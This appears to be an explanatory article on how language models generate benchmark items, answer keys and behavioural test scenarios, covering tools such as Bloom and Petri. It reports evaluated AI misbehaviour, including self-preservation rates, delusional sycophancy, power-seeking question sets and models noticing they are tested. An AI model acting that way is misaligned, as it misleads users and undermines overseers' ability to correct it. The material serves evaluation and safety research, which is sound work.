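# Using language models to write AI evaluations and propose research ideas: methods, checks and quality risks

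## What language models are asked to generate, and why

An evaluation of a language model is a test in which researchers give the model questions or tasks and score its responses. They use the scores to compare models or to decide whether one is safe to release. A published test with a set scoring procedure is usually called a benchmark. People wrote the early benchmarks by hand or took the questions from school and professional exams. Since about 2022, research groups have also used language models to write benchmarks, and they now ask the same models to propose what to study next. The models write both tests and proposals fluently, but fluency is little indication of whether a test measures anything or a proposed study would work.

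### The parts of a test item

An *item* is one unit of a test. The simplest items consist of a question and an *answer key*, the answer that the test counts as correct. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the model reads a word problem and produces a number, which a program checks against the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K to distinguish the phenomenon that a benchmark claims to measure (here multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task that stands in for it (the word problems) and the metric that turns answers into a score (exact match). A human or a model can write a test with a sound task and metric that still fails to measure the intended phenomenon.

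Many tasks have no single correct answer. For these, the grader uses a *rubric*, a list of written criteria, instead of or alongside an answer key. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, describe SessionFarmer, a system that turns logs of programmers working with AI assistants into programming tests. Each test item has hidden unit tests, which are small programs that check what the submitted code does, and a rubric for the code's clarity, design and fit with the surrounding project. The grader scores every submission three times, giving each criterion 0 for a defect that would block the change, 1 for acceptable work or 2 for clearly good work. A submission passes the rubric if its median total is at least 3 out of 6 and no criterion gets a 0 in more than one of the three gradings.

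Researchers write scenarios to study how a model behaves rather than what it can do. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Bloom, a tool that builds each scenario from a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt (standing instructions for the tested model) and an environment, which may include simulated tools. The scenario plays out as a conversation, and another model scores the transcript from 0 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour under study. A score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence.

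The arithmetic at the end is simple. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, write a benchmark as a set of N tasks plus a verifier v, which takes a task t and a model's response y and returns a number between 0 and 1. The model's score is the average:

score = (1/N) × Σ v(tᵢ, yᵢ)

A wrong answer key makes v wrong for that item, and nothing in the average reveals it.

### Reliability and validity

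A test is *reliable* to the degree that repeating it, with nothing relevant changed, gives the same result. It is *valid* to the degree that its score supports the conclusion people draw from it. For example, a written test on road signs could be very reliable if the same candidate got nearly the same mark every week and any two examiners marked the paper alike. But it would have low validity as a test of driving, because someone can know every sign and still be unable to turn across oncoming traffic.

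Tests of language models have problems with both reliability and validity. Lu and colleagues ran each task three times for every combination of model and supporting software, and in 22.8% of cases the three results were not all the same. Bean and colleagues illustrate the validity problem with AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models of the time handled badly. Only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

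The distinction between reliability and validity matters more than usual when a model writes the test, because easily generated items make only reliability easier to check. Researchers can estimate reliability by running the test again or by generating a second batch of items and comparing the results. To check validity, they need evidence from outside the test, such as an expert's reading of the items or the tested model's performance on real work.

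### Who writes, who answers, who grades

The *generator* is the model that writes the items. The *test-taker* is the model that the test measures. A *judge* is a model that grades answers or rates the quality of items or ideas. A *quality reviewer* is a judge that rates items before the test runs and can reject them. It has a separate name because that job raises its own problems.

One model can hold several of these roles, and some combinations make the evaluation circular because the model being tested, or a closely related model, helps build or grade the test. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system, BenchHarness, that used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol to build 16 benchmarks. GPT-6.1-Sol was also one of the two models that rated the items, and it assisted the human reviewers who checked the answer keys. It then took the tests, and came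 first or tied for first on six of the seven that combine images with text. The reviewers did find 98.2% of the items correct, and GPT-6.1-Sol may simply be the strongest model tested, but the scores alone cannot distinguish that explanation from *self-bias*, the advantage a model has on a test that it wrote or graded itself.

Using a model to evaluate itself does not necessarily raise its score. Anthropic published Bloom evaluations of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, and used Opus 4.1 at every stage of them. On the self-preservation test, Opus 4.1 showed the behaviour in 85% of its own conversations, one of the worse results. But this circular design leaves no way to tell how much the score has shifted, or in which direction.

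| Roles that one model holds | Circular? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and test-taker | Yes | The model's own mistakes enter the answer key as correct answers |
| Test-taker and judge | Yes | The model grades its own work |
| Test-taker and quality reviewer | Yes | The model can reject items whose keys contradict it |
| Generator and judge, with an unrelated test-taker | No | A misunderstanding in the item comes back in the grade |
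| Generator and quality reviewer, with an unrelated test-taker | No | The reviewer overlooks the faults it made as a writer |
| One role only, with unrelated models in the others | No | Errors that all the models share remain |

SessionFarmer divides its work among a task author, a validator, a test author, a "blind" solver that tries the task as a check on the tests, and a judge. A team could use one model for all five roles, with a different prompt for each. That would still catch careless drafts, but I expect it would be much less effective against a misconception that the model has in every role.

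### Why groups hand the work to models

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the maximum and the differences between their scores are too small to distinguish from noise. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

That count depends on a modelling choice. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the standard error of the gap. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. To calculate the standard error, they replace the number of items with its square root so that a few very large tests do not dominate. For a test of 1,000 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, this gives an index of about 0.79, which is high saturation. Using the full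 1,000 instead gives an index below 0.001. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items for every benchmark in their sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order changed little. It is therefore safer to rely on the broad pattern that many tests no longer separate the best models well than on the figure of 29.

Expert effort seems to slow benchmark saturation. In the same sample, expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* gives the example of GPQA, a set of hard science questions from the end of 2023. Many experts reviewed each question and tried answering one another's, and the set lasted until the winter of 2025.

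The second reason to automate is the time such work takes. *Introducing FrontierCode*, the company Cognition's account of its own 2026 programming benchmark, puts the work at 40 hours per task, with more than 20 maintainers of open-source software taking part. The full set of 150 tasks would therefore take about 6,000 hours. Anthropic needed a few days to conceive, refine and generate four Bloom evaluations. A simulated conversation is much simpler to produce than a vetted programming task, so the two figures do not measure a saving on the same product, but they do show why automation is attractive. For grading, RAND, an American policy research institute, reports that its best automated rubric grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-expert people, for several orders of magnitude less time and money.

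Published items also leak into training data, and a model that has trained on a question may answer it from memory. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that people had screened for quality, increasingly reflect how much the model saw of the relevant code repositories in training. Generating new items on demand, as Bloom does by producing different scenarios on every run, is probably only a partial remedy. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is thin, but it fits their view that developers can tune models to a familiar format without seeing the questions.

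### From datasets to pipelines

An early large set of partly model-written evaluations came from Anthropic in 2022. It had about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as a model's inclination to seek wealth or its willingness to coordinate with other AIs. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and a language model wrote the rest, one per request. Crowd workers spot-checked the model's questions. A 2024 audit found faults in both the human-written and model-written parts, including categories with reversed answer keys. It also estimated that 45% of the AI safety benchmarks in the SafetyPrompts database contained model-written items. Bean and colleagues reviewed a wider collection, which runs to 2024 and covers all kinds of language model benchmarks. In that collection, 31.2% of benchmarks used items from a language model, 43.3% had items written by their own authors,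 and many mixed sources.

Systems from 2025 and 2026 delegate more of the job to agents, which are models that work through many steps and use tools. A researcher gives Bloom a description of a behaviour, and its agents interpret the description, devise scenarios, run the conversations and grade them. BenchHarness starts from a request in ordinary language, such as one for a test of whether a model can follow one speaker while others talk over them. It looks for suitable existing datasets, writes test items from them and reviews the items. It can then use a tested model's mistakes to guide the next batch. SessionFarmer builds tasks from work that programmers have already done, and has produced 242 from 61 public code repositories.

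By the autumn of 2026, researchers had begun to test how well agents write evaluations. *AutoDataBench* (2026) compares agents that write new tasks and keeps everything else fixed. The model taking the test is always DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and an analyst writes the rubric after reading that model's 144 recorded attempts at existing tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave each of five agents up to 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive programming benchmark, then did the same for a second benchmark. They checked whether the ten substitutes ranked ten models in the same order as the originals. The best substitute put 69% of the pairs of models in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. They conclude that such benchmarks are still far from reliable replacements.

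### Research directions, and what would settle them

A *research direction* is a proposed question or project, anything from a single sentence to a full plan. A usable one has a question, a method and an expected result. Without an expected result, the proposer can claim almost any outcome as a success. For example, a generator might ask whether padding an answer raises the grade a judge gives it. The method would be to take 300 graded answers, have someone lengthen each one without adding content, and send them back to the same judge. The expected result might be a gain of at least half a point on a ten-point scale, and no gain would count against the idea.

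Generating research ideas uses the same roles as writing tests, with a generator to propose and a judge to rank, but research ideas have no answer key. Anyone can check a mathematics item by redoing the calculation, or a programming item by running the code. Finding out whether padding raises grades requires an experiment. A judge can rate the proposal for clarity, novelty and feasibility, but those ratings are opinions about a plan. Even after the experiment answers the question, it may take longer to learn whether the question was worth the effort.

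Scenario items are harder to check than questions with an answer key, but easier to check than research directions. No key determines whether a conversation shows self-preservation, but people can read the conversation and decide for themselves. Anthropic checked Bloom's judge this way, by labelling 40 transcripts by hand and comparing those labels with the judge's scores. An equivalent check of 40 research directions would require carrying out 40 projects.

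## Generating questions with answers

Most systems that write questions with answer keys follow the same steps. Someone states what the test should measure, and the system (or the person running it) chooses topics and question formats. The generator receives some examples or source material, then writes the questions and their answers. The last step is to count what the set covers and write more questions where coverage is thin. The *seed* is everything the generator starts from: the description of the test, the examples and the settings.

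Systems differ mainly in how much the seed contains. With a short seed, the generator has to supply the topics, facts and answers from memory. Errors in the answer key are then hard to spot because there is nothing to compare the key with.

### Starting from examples

The simplest starting material for generating questions is a description and a few examples. The 2024 audit of Anthropic's model-written questions included a method of this kind for writing better ones. For the power-seeking category, the researchers wrote ten examples by hand, each with a line of reasoning, a question, two possible replies and a label for the reply that shows the behaviour. In one example, the model is invited to head the editing committee for a new edition of the Bible, and accepting is labelled as the power-seeking reply.

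Each request to the generator combined the description of the behaviour, five randomly chosen examples and one of 15 extra instructions, such as setting the question in a particular historical period or making it answerable with yes or no. The generator wrote 40 questions per request, the most that would fit in a single response. Anthropic's 2022 method had needed one request to write each question and another to decide which reply showed the behaviour. The larger batches cut costs and tended to reduce duplicates, probably because the questions already written were in the generator's context. A judge scored the questions, and the researchers generated more until each category had enough that scored at least 7 out of 10.

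The extra instructions mostly change the framing of a question. No step in the recipe counts topics, so a set could contain hundreds of questions about political office and two about control of computer systems without anyone noticing. The generator also writes the labels, in the same response as the questions.

### Choosing topics before writing

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, which needs only a statement of the subject to generate a test. For one mathematics test, the whole statement was "Number Theory". The generator expands the statement into a fuller description and lists *attributes*, which are properties an item can have, with several possible values for each. In a test on medical research, one attribute might be the field of medicine and another the kind of study. Before each item, the system picks values at random and adds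 them to the prompt, so one request might call for a cardiology trial and the next for a survey of cancer patients. The generator writes five candidates for each item, and the system keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from that of the examples in the prompt.

When GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, generated the mathematics items, these two steps made the wording more varied but had almost no effect on the variety of skills tested. Problems with different wording can test the same skill, as when a problem about a train and one about a bakery need the same equation. Yuan and colleagues measured the variety of skills by giving the items to 12 models, most of them small, and counting how many models got one item in each pair right and the other wrong. The average was 36.5% of the models when the items were generated without attributes and 36.6% when both steps were used.

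BenchMaker's generator generates the attributes for a subject itself, whereas *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes its topics from an existing benchmark. The system condenses that benchmark into a *domain card*, which lists its broad topics, characteristic terms and any requirements about language or images. The generator is given the card but not the original questions. An organisation that made the card itself could therefore have an outside model write a test on confidential material without giving it the documents.

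BenchBench then sets quotas for topic, question format, depth of reasoning (five levels) and intent, which is either standard or adversarial. Adversarial items target ways in which models tend to fail. Depth and intent are set separately, since a one-step question can still be adversarial. After each batch, the system checks its running totals against the quotas and requests more items where it falls short. Zheng and colleagues produced 16,669 items this way, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs.

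Quotas have two weaknesses. The card is based on an existing benchmark, so a topic missing from that benchmark gets no quota. The generator also labels the difficulty of its own questions, so it can fill the quota for the deepest level by mislabeling easy ones.

The BenchMaker experiments suggest that a model's difficulty labels can be almost useless. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write questions at ten levels of difficulty, from primary school to beyond the best human experts, in 13 subjects including psychology and law. The correlation between the requested level and the error rate of the 12 models tested was 0.021, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Asking GPT-4o mini to rate the finished questions raised the correlation only to 0.089. It rose to 0.415 when the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer each question several times and measured difficulty by the share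 of its answers that disagreed with the key. Current models may judge difficulty better, but there is little reason to rely on their ratings when having the generator answer its own questions takes little compute.

Attributes and quotas spread questions over a subject without regard to where models are weak. AutoBencher first searches for topics worth testing. Xiong and colleagues describe it as combining that search with questions based on retrieved documents. To find hard topics, a system can write a few questions on each of many candidates, give them to some models, and write the rest of its questions on the topics with the lowest scores. The resulting test is good at exposing weaknesses, but its average score is a poor measure of performance on the whole subject because the search has left out the topics where models do well.

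### Building items from existing data

BenchHarness, a system by Xiong and colleagues, draws on a library of annotated datasets, which contain images, recordings or texts that already have labels or answers. One agent divides the user's request into one to three subtasks. A second agent searches for datasets for each subtask, inspects sample records from the promising ones, and drafts a short plan for using them. A third agent divides the target number of items, 200 in each of the published tests, among the subtasks and datasets. If no dataset fits a subtask, the system revises the subtask.

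The system then works through the records one at a time. For each record, it sketches two or three possible questions, searching the web if an idea needs extra facts. It develops one idea into a complete item and reviews it. It can repair the item once before a final review accepts or rejects it.

One published example, from a test of reasoning about animals, began as a photograph labelled "German Shepherd". The system found evidence that the breed's traditional job was to patrol the edge of a grazing area and keep the flock inside. It then wrote a scenario in which the dog and the human handlers on a farm swap duties. The question is which swap would take away the breed's characteristic job while still leaving the dog with useful work. Answering it requires recognising the breed, recalling its history and applying that history to the farm, whereas the original record tested only recognition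 of the breed.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What the answer key rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 recipe | Description of a behaviour, five examples, one varied instruction | Batches of 40 questions with two replies each | The generator's label |
| BenchMaker | A short statement of the subject | Multiple-choice items with worked reasoning and an estimate of difficulty | The generator's reasoning, checked against its own repeated attempts |
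| BenchBench | A domain card and quotas | Items in several formats, with labels for topic, depth and intent | The generator's reference answer |
| BenchHarness | A request in ordinary language and a library of annotated datasets | Items with text, images or audio, and the evidence for each answer | Annotations, retrieved facts and the generator's reasoning |

### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to test whether models can interpret medical trial results. The topic is the size of a treatment effect, and the format is multiple choice. The source is a passage reporting that a drug cut the rate of heart attacks from 8% to 6% during a trial. The generator writes the question "How many patients must doctors treat to prevent one heart attack?"

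Without the drug, 8 patients in every 100 have the event, and with it 6 do. Treating 100 patients therefore prevents two events, and treating 50 prevents one:

1 / (0.08 − 0.06) = 50

Doctors call this figure the *number needed to treat*. The question omits this term because a model could otherwise fail for not knowing it or succeed by recalling a formula.

The item now needs wrong options. A good wrong option is the answer that a particular mistake leads to. Random numbers would be of little use, since a test-taker could dismiss one such as 3,000 without doing any arithmetic.

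| Option | How a test-taker would arrive at it |
|---|---|
| 50 | Correct: 1 divided by the difference between the two rates |
| 4 | Divides 1 by the relative reduction (the drug prevents a quarter of the events, and 1 / 0.25 = 4) |
| 25 | Works out the relative reduction, 25%, and reads it as a number of patients |
| 17 | Divides 1 by the rate in treated patients (1 / 0.06, rounded) and ignores the other group |

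A generator can produce such options by reasoning about likely mistakes, as BenchMaker prompts it to do. Another method is to collect real mistakes. When Yuan and colleagues turned MATH, a human-written set of mathematics problems, into a multiple-choice test, they had four models answer every problem ten times and used the three most common wrong answers as options. This ensures that each wrong option has misled at least one model. It may also make the test harder for those four models and related models than for others, because the wrong options come from the four models' own errors.

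BenchHarness specifies how the right answer differs from the closest wrong ones before it writes any of the options. One of its art questions concerns a Chinese painting that adapts an earlier work. Each of the four options pairs one of two candidates for the earlier work with one of two claims about the ceramics and dress in the painting, either that the painter kept the old styles or that he updated them to those of his own time. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash chose the right earlier work but the wrong claim. This design makes every option plausible, but a test-taker who knows only one of the two facts has a 50% chance of guessing the right option.

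The options also change what the item measures. When Yuan and colleagues removed the options from BenchMaker's hardest mathematics items and asked for a written answer, the error rate rose from 76.8% to 86.5%. They attribute the rise to models using the options as clues. Adding more options soon stopped making questions harder, perhaps because the generator could not produce more convincing wrong answers.

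### What grounding settles

*Grounding* means tying an item to something outside the generator that determines the correct answer. In the drug-trial item, that is the passage. Without it, the generator would have to reproduce a real trial's results from its training data. If it gave 7% instead of 6%, the answer key would incorrectly be 100, and the question would look just as good.

Models also tend to repeat their mistakes. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write answer keys for human-written questions. On average, a model's score relative to other models was higher under its own key than under the human key, because a model that gets a question wrong when writing the key is likely to make the same mistake when taking the test.

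BenchMaker tries to catch such errors without an outside source. The generator checks its work at each stage of writing an item and starts again if it finds a fault. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one. On the mathematics items, these checks raised a judge's correctness score from 0.623 to 1.019, on a scale where the human-written benchmark scores 1. They seem to work well against occasional slips, but a mistake that the generator makes every time would get through because it would produce no disagreement.

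Some generated questions have no correct answer, so no check can find one. In one of BenchMaker's sample items, a man accepts an award and forgets to thank his sister, who organised the event that earned it. The question asks how she is most likely to respond, and in all four options she congratulates him and then says that she feels overlooked. The key is C, but it is hard to see why C is better than the other options. When Yuan and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker items by hand, they found three with a wrong key and three with no correct option, so 7.5% were faulty.

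The outside source can be a document that supplies facts for the question, as in the drug-trial item, or an annotated dataset that supplies an existing label, such as the breed of a dog. For programming questions, the generator can write a solution and some inputs, and a computer then runs the solution on those inputs to produce the answer key. AutoCodeBench, one of the systems that Zheng and colleagues mention, runs code in roughly this way, inside an isolated environment. A program could also do the division in the drug-trial item, which would remove the risk of an arithmetic error.

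Grounding leaves several kinds of error in place:

- **The source is wrong.** BenchHarness instructs its dataset-searching agent to treat existing annotations as trusted facts. If somebody labelled a Belgian Malinois as a German Shepherd, the mistake can pass into the new question and its key.
- **The generator misreads the source.** It might take the fall from 8% to 6% for a relative reduction of 2%, and calculate from that.
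- **The question asks for more than the source can settle.** If the trial rounded its rates to whole percentages, the true difference could be anywhere between about one and three percentage points, and the number needed to treat between about 33 and 100. The key of 50 is safe only if the question says to use the rates as given. The figure also applies only to the length of the trial, since a longer treatment might prevent more events.
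- **The program solves a different problem.** Running code shows what the code returns. If the question asks for the median and the generator's solution calculates the mean, every output in the key is an accurate mean.
- **The last step is still the generator's own.** In the German Shepherd question, the label settles the breed and the retrieved evidence settles the history, but only the generator's reasoning settles which of the invented swaps fits best.

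Human reviewers found 1.8% of BenchHarness items incorrect, compared with 7.5% of BenchMaker items. Grounding probably explains some of the gap, but the choice of generator might too, since BenchHarness used GPT-6.1-Sol, a far stronger model than BenchMaker's GPT-4o mini.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a version of BenchHarness that picked datasets by matching text, without inspecting any records or planning how to use them. The share of items that passed the final review fell from 72% to 26.5% in a test on artworks, from 71% to 52.5% in one with misleading descriptions of photographs, and from 87% to 80.5% in one on whether a recording contains enough information to answer a question. Both versions built their items from existing data, so the comparison shows the value of choosing the data carefully rather than the value of using existing data at all. The model that wrote the items also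 did the final review, and its approval is weaker evidence than a human check.

### Learning from mistakes

Once BenchMaker has a first set of items, it uses the generator's own wrong answers to write harder items. It ranks the items by how often the generator's attempts differ from the answer key, takes eight at random from the top 16, and asks for a question harder than those. An item drops in the ranking each time it serves as an example, so the same few do not shape the whole set. On the mathematics test, this raised the error rate on the hardest fifth of the items from 51.5% to 68.3%. Adding advice on what makes a question hard, such as more reasoning steps or a less familiar topic, raised it to 76.8%.

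Part of that gain may be spurious. Over the same two steps, the judge's correctness score fell from 1.019 to 0.930. The ranking cannot distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer key, because the generator disagrees with the key in both cases, so faulty questions can become examples for generating later ones. Some of the difficulty also comes from irrelevant detail. One sample question refers to a diagram that does not exist, describes an apartment building with irregular balconies, and asks for the probability that a randomly chosen balcony is larger than 8 square metres. Answering it takes one short integral, which gives every balcony an area of 14 square metres, so the probability is 1.

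BenchHarness studies the mistakes of a separate model and checks the answer key first. The loop has five steps:

1. A test-taker answers the current set. For the tests with images and text, this was Qwen3.8-27B, another Alibaba model.
2. An agent goes through the wrong answers and sets aside any item whose key it cannot confirm.
3. It compares the remaining mistakes with similar questions that the model got right, to work out what misled the model.
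4. It writes advice for new items. It then imagines the easiest question that would follow the advice, and tightens the wording if that question would avoid the difficulty.
5. The system returns to the original records, writes new items with the advice in hand, and tests the same model again.

If no confirmed mistakes remain, the agent gives no advice. A simpler loop could keep every item the model failed, but it would also keep items with wrong answer keys.

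Suppose that a model answers 4 to the drug-trial question. The agent confirms that 50 is correct, then finds that the model solved a similar question in which the passage gave patient counts (80 events per 1,000 without the drug and 60 with it). The agent might reasonably guess that percentages lead the model to calculate the relative reduction. Its advice would be to look for trials that report percentages and to include the answer based on the relative reduction among the options. A trial in which the rate fell from 3% to 2% would work, because the correct answer is 100 and using the relative reduction gives 3. If the model gets that question right and fails elsewhere, the guess was wrong and the next round can drop it.

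Fourteen of the 16 published BenchHarness tests went through one or two such rounds. Xiong and colleagues compared versions of three tests with and without a round. The round raised the share of items passing the final review by 7.5 to 10 percentage points, and the judges' quality scores stayed about the same.

The loop makes the test less fair to the model that supplied the mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B's mistakes guided the image tests, and it was then compared on them with models whose weaknesses nobody had studied, so its scores may make it look worse than it is relative to those models. Using feedback from several models should reduce the problem. ArenaBencher does this when it rewrites existing items while keeping what they are meant to test.

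## Generating scenarios that test behaviour

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, generates conversations for studying behaviour that a test with an answer key cannot show, such as a chatbot going along with a user's delusions. The chatbot may do so in one conversation and not in the next, and it may start only after several messages.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool *Bloom* to build tests of four behaviours. One is *delusional sycophancy*, in which a model endorses a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs and makes them worse, when it should bring the conversation back to reality or offer suitable guidance.

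### From a description to a transcript

The seed for this test contained the definition, two real examples of sycophancy in conversations about health, and some settings. Each conversation could last up to five turns (a turn is one user message and one reply), and the tested model had to answer without reasoning first. Bloom then works through four stages.

In the *understanding* stage, a model reads the seed and explains how the behaviour comes about, why it matters and what the examples show. The later stages receive this explanation as context, which keeps them on the subject and makes refusals less likely. Refusal is a risk when a model has to impersonate someone in a psychotic episode.

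In the *ideation* stage, a model writes the scenarios and notes how the behaviour might appear in each. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with a pet. A full scenario might add that the user is a widower who lives alone, is talking to a general-purpose assistant, and believes his cat has begun to advise him about his medication.

The *rollout* stage turns the scenario into a conversation. A model writes the system prompt and the opening message, then plays the user and simulates the output of any tools, reacting to what the tested model does. If it expresses doubt about the cat, the widower might reply that his daughter laughed at him too. The conversation ends when it reaches the turn limit or the behaviour appears.

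In the *judgment* stage, the judge scores each transcript out of 10 for the behaviour. If the researcher wants, it also scores other qualities, such as how realistic the scenario was or whether the tested model seemed to detect that it was in a test. A *meta-judge* then writes a report on the whole set.

Because the simulated user improvises, two conversations from the same scenario can go in different directions. This makes Bloom a poor choice for experiments where two conditions must differ by exactly one word, although it can run fixed single-message tests. Gupta and colleagues also advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a proof is correct, because the judge may be unable to determine this.

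### The elicitation rate

Bloom's main result is the *elicitation rate*:

elicitation rate = conversations scored 7 or more / all conversations

The elicitation rate can differ a lot from the average score. If 100 conversations all score 6, the average is 6 and the rate is 0%. If 50 score 2 and 50 score 10, the average is still 6 but the rate is 50%. The rate is usually more informative for a behaviour like delusional sycophancy, where a few severe cases matter more than many slightly flattering replies.

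Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations on each of the 16 models. For three models from 2025, Anthropic reports delusional sycophancy rates of 0% (Claude Opus 4.5), 2% (Kimi K2 Thinking) and 88% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The gap between Gemini's rate and the other two is well beyond chance. With 100 unrelated conversations and a true rate of 50%, chance alone would usually move the result by up to 10 percentage points either way. Bloom writes its scenarios to bring the behaviour out, so these rates don't estimate how often real users get such replies. A different seed would give different rates, so Gupta and colleagues ask people to cite the seed with their results.

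The *diversity* setting is the fraction of conversations that get a new base scenario instead of a variant of one. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 conversations has ten base scenarios, and Bloom alters each one four times to produce the other 40. A variant might replace the widower with a student and the cat with a parrot. These 50 conversations provide less information than 50 separate scenarios would, because the variants tend to produce similar results.

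Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. The scores hardly changed for scenarios that almost always or almost never brought out the behaviour. They varied most for scenarios with middling average scores, where a small change in the conversation could change the result. Scores for variants of a single base scenario followed the same pattern. Repeated runs are therefore most useful for the middling scenarios, and for the others the money is better spent on testing new situations.

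### Exploring with Petri

Unlike Bloom, which tests for a specified behaviour, Petri is for finding behaviours that nobody has specified. Anthropic released it in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction for a scenario, and an *auditor* model builds the scenario during the conversation, simulating the users and the tools. The auditor can rewind the conversation to try another approach, or write part of the tested model's reply. A judge then scores the transcript for many kinds of misbehaviour.

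This freedom helps to uncover problems, but it makes frequencies hard to interpret. If a behaviour appears on the auditor's sixth attempt, that shows it can occur but doesn't give a meaningful rate. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the 181 scenario instructions could bring out a given behaviour. In a collection of case studies found with Petri, Anthropic checked the transcripts by hand and gave only rough estimates of frequency. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first to discover a behaviour, then Bloom to measure it.

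The current version, Petri 3.0, can also run Bloom's more focused tests. With its release, Anthropic handed development over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people outside the company would see the results as neutral. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *system cards*, which describe how the company tested a model before release, now rely heavily on generated scenarios. The cards report an "automated behavioural audit" that works much like Petri. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of third-party notes on the method, the audit consists of 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, with scores on roughly 30 dimensions. People wrote the descriptions, so the models supply the details and dialogue but not the basic ideas.

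In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. Two months later, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) made the same claim about the next model and described the audit as Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test. By then, Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment testing, which it acknowledges "still has limits".

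### Whether Bloom finds a behaviour that is there

Nobody knows the true rate of delusional sycophancy in a released model, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models whose behaviour they had set themselves. They wrote ten system prompts, each telling Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one quirk, such as flattery or a belief that inanimate objects deserve moral concern. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each prompted model and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and did this three times. The judge and the model that played the user could not see the quirk prompt.

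Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. For example, the elicitation rate for defending objects was near 0 without the prompt and about 70% with it. The exception was self-promotion, where the prompted model's rate was no higher than the unprompted model's. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the prompted one, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect.

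This was an easy test, however, because the prompt that produced each quirk used the same description as the seed. The tested model had instructions to do exactly what the judge had instructions to look for. A quirk picked up in training might be subtler, or appear only in situations the description does not cover. Differences between two released models will often be smaller too.

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues had 11 models score 40 hand-labelled transcripts covering 12 behaviours. They compared each model's scores with the human labels using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.23.

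With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.93, which is enough to conclude that Opus 4.1 ranks a mixed set of transcripts much as the developers do. The transcripts provide almost no evidence about delusional sycophancy in particular, because they are spread over 12 behaviours, with three or four for each. The set is also too small to show whether Opus 4.1 is more lenient towards transcripts of its own model.

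A judge can rank every transcript correctly and still give an inaccurate elicitation rate. If it is slightly too harsh, it can push many of the 6s up to 7, over the threshold. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by grouping the scores as low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1's scores matched the human labels most often in the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements showed no consistent pattern.

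The ranking of the judges is less reliable than the result for Opus 4.1. Gupta and colleagues had revised the judge's instructions to correct mistakes they saw during development, and they acknowledge that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made many of these mistakes. GPT-5 might have scored higher with instructions revised around its own errors. The experiment supports using Opus 4.1 with these instructions, but it does not show which model would judge best if equal effort went into revising the instructions for each.

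GPT-5 was also less consistent than the Claude models. When each judge scored the same 50 transcripts five times, GPT-5's scores often changed, while the Claude models' scores almost never did. Averaging several GPT-5 scores would reduce this problem but cost more.

### How the generator changes the result

Bloom uses a model at every stage, and a different model can produce a different test from the same description. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 scenarios to test for political bias. Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant and Kimi K2 the most with a conservative slant. Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote requests for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. A model that is even-handed about policy but shows a political leaning when asked for its opinion could therefore pass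 GPT-5's test and fail Grok 4's.

The instructions also affected the questions Opus 4.1 wrote. When it could search the web and had links to the two main American parties' platforms, its questions became neutral and focused heavily on policy. Two politically charged examples, one from each side, made the questions more charged in both directions.

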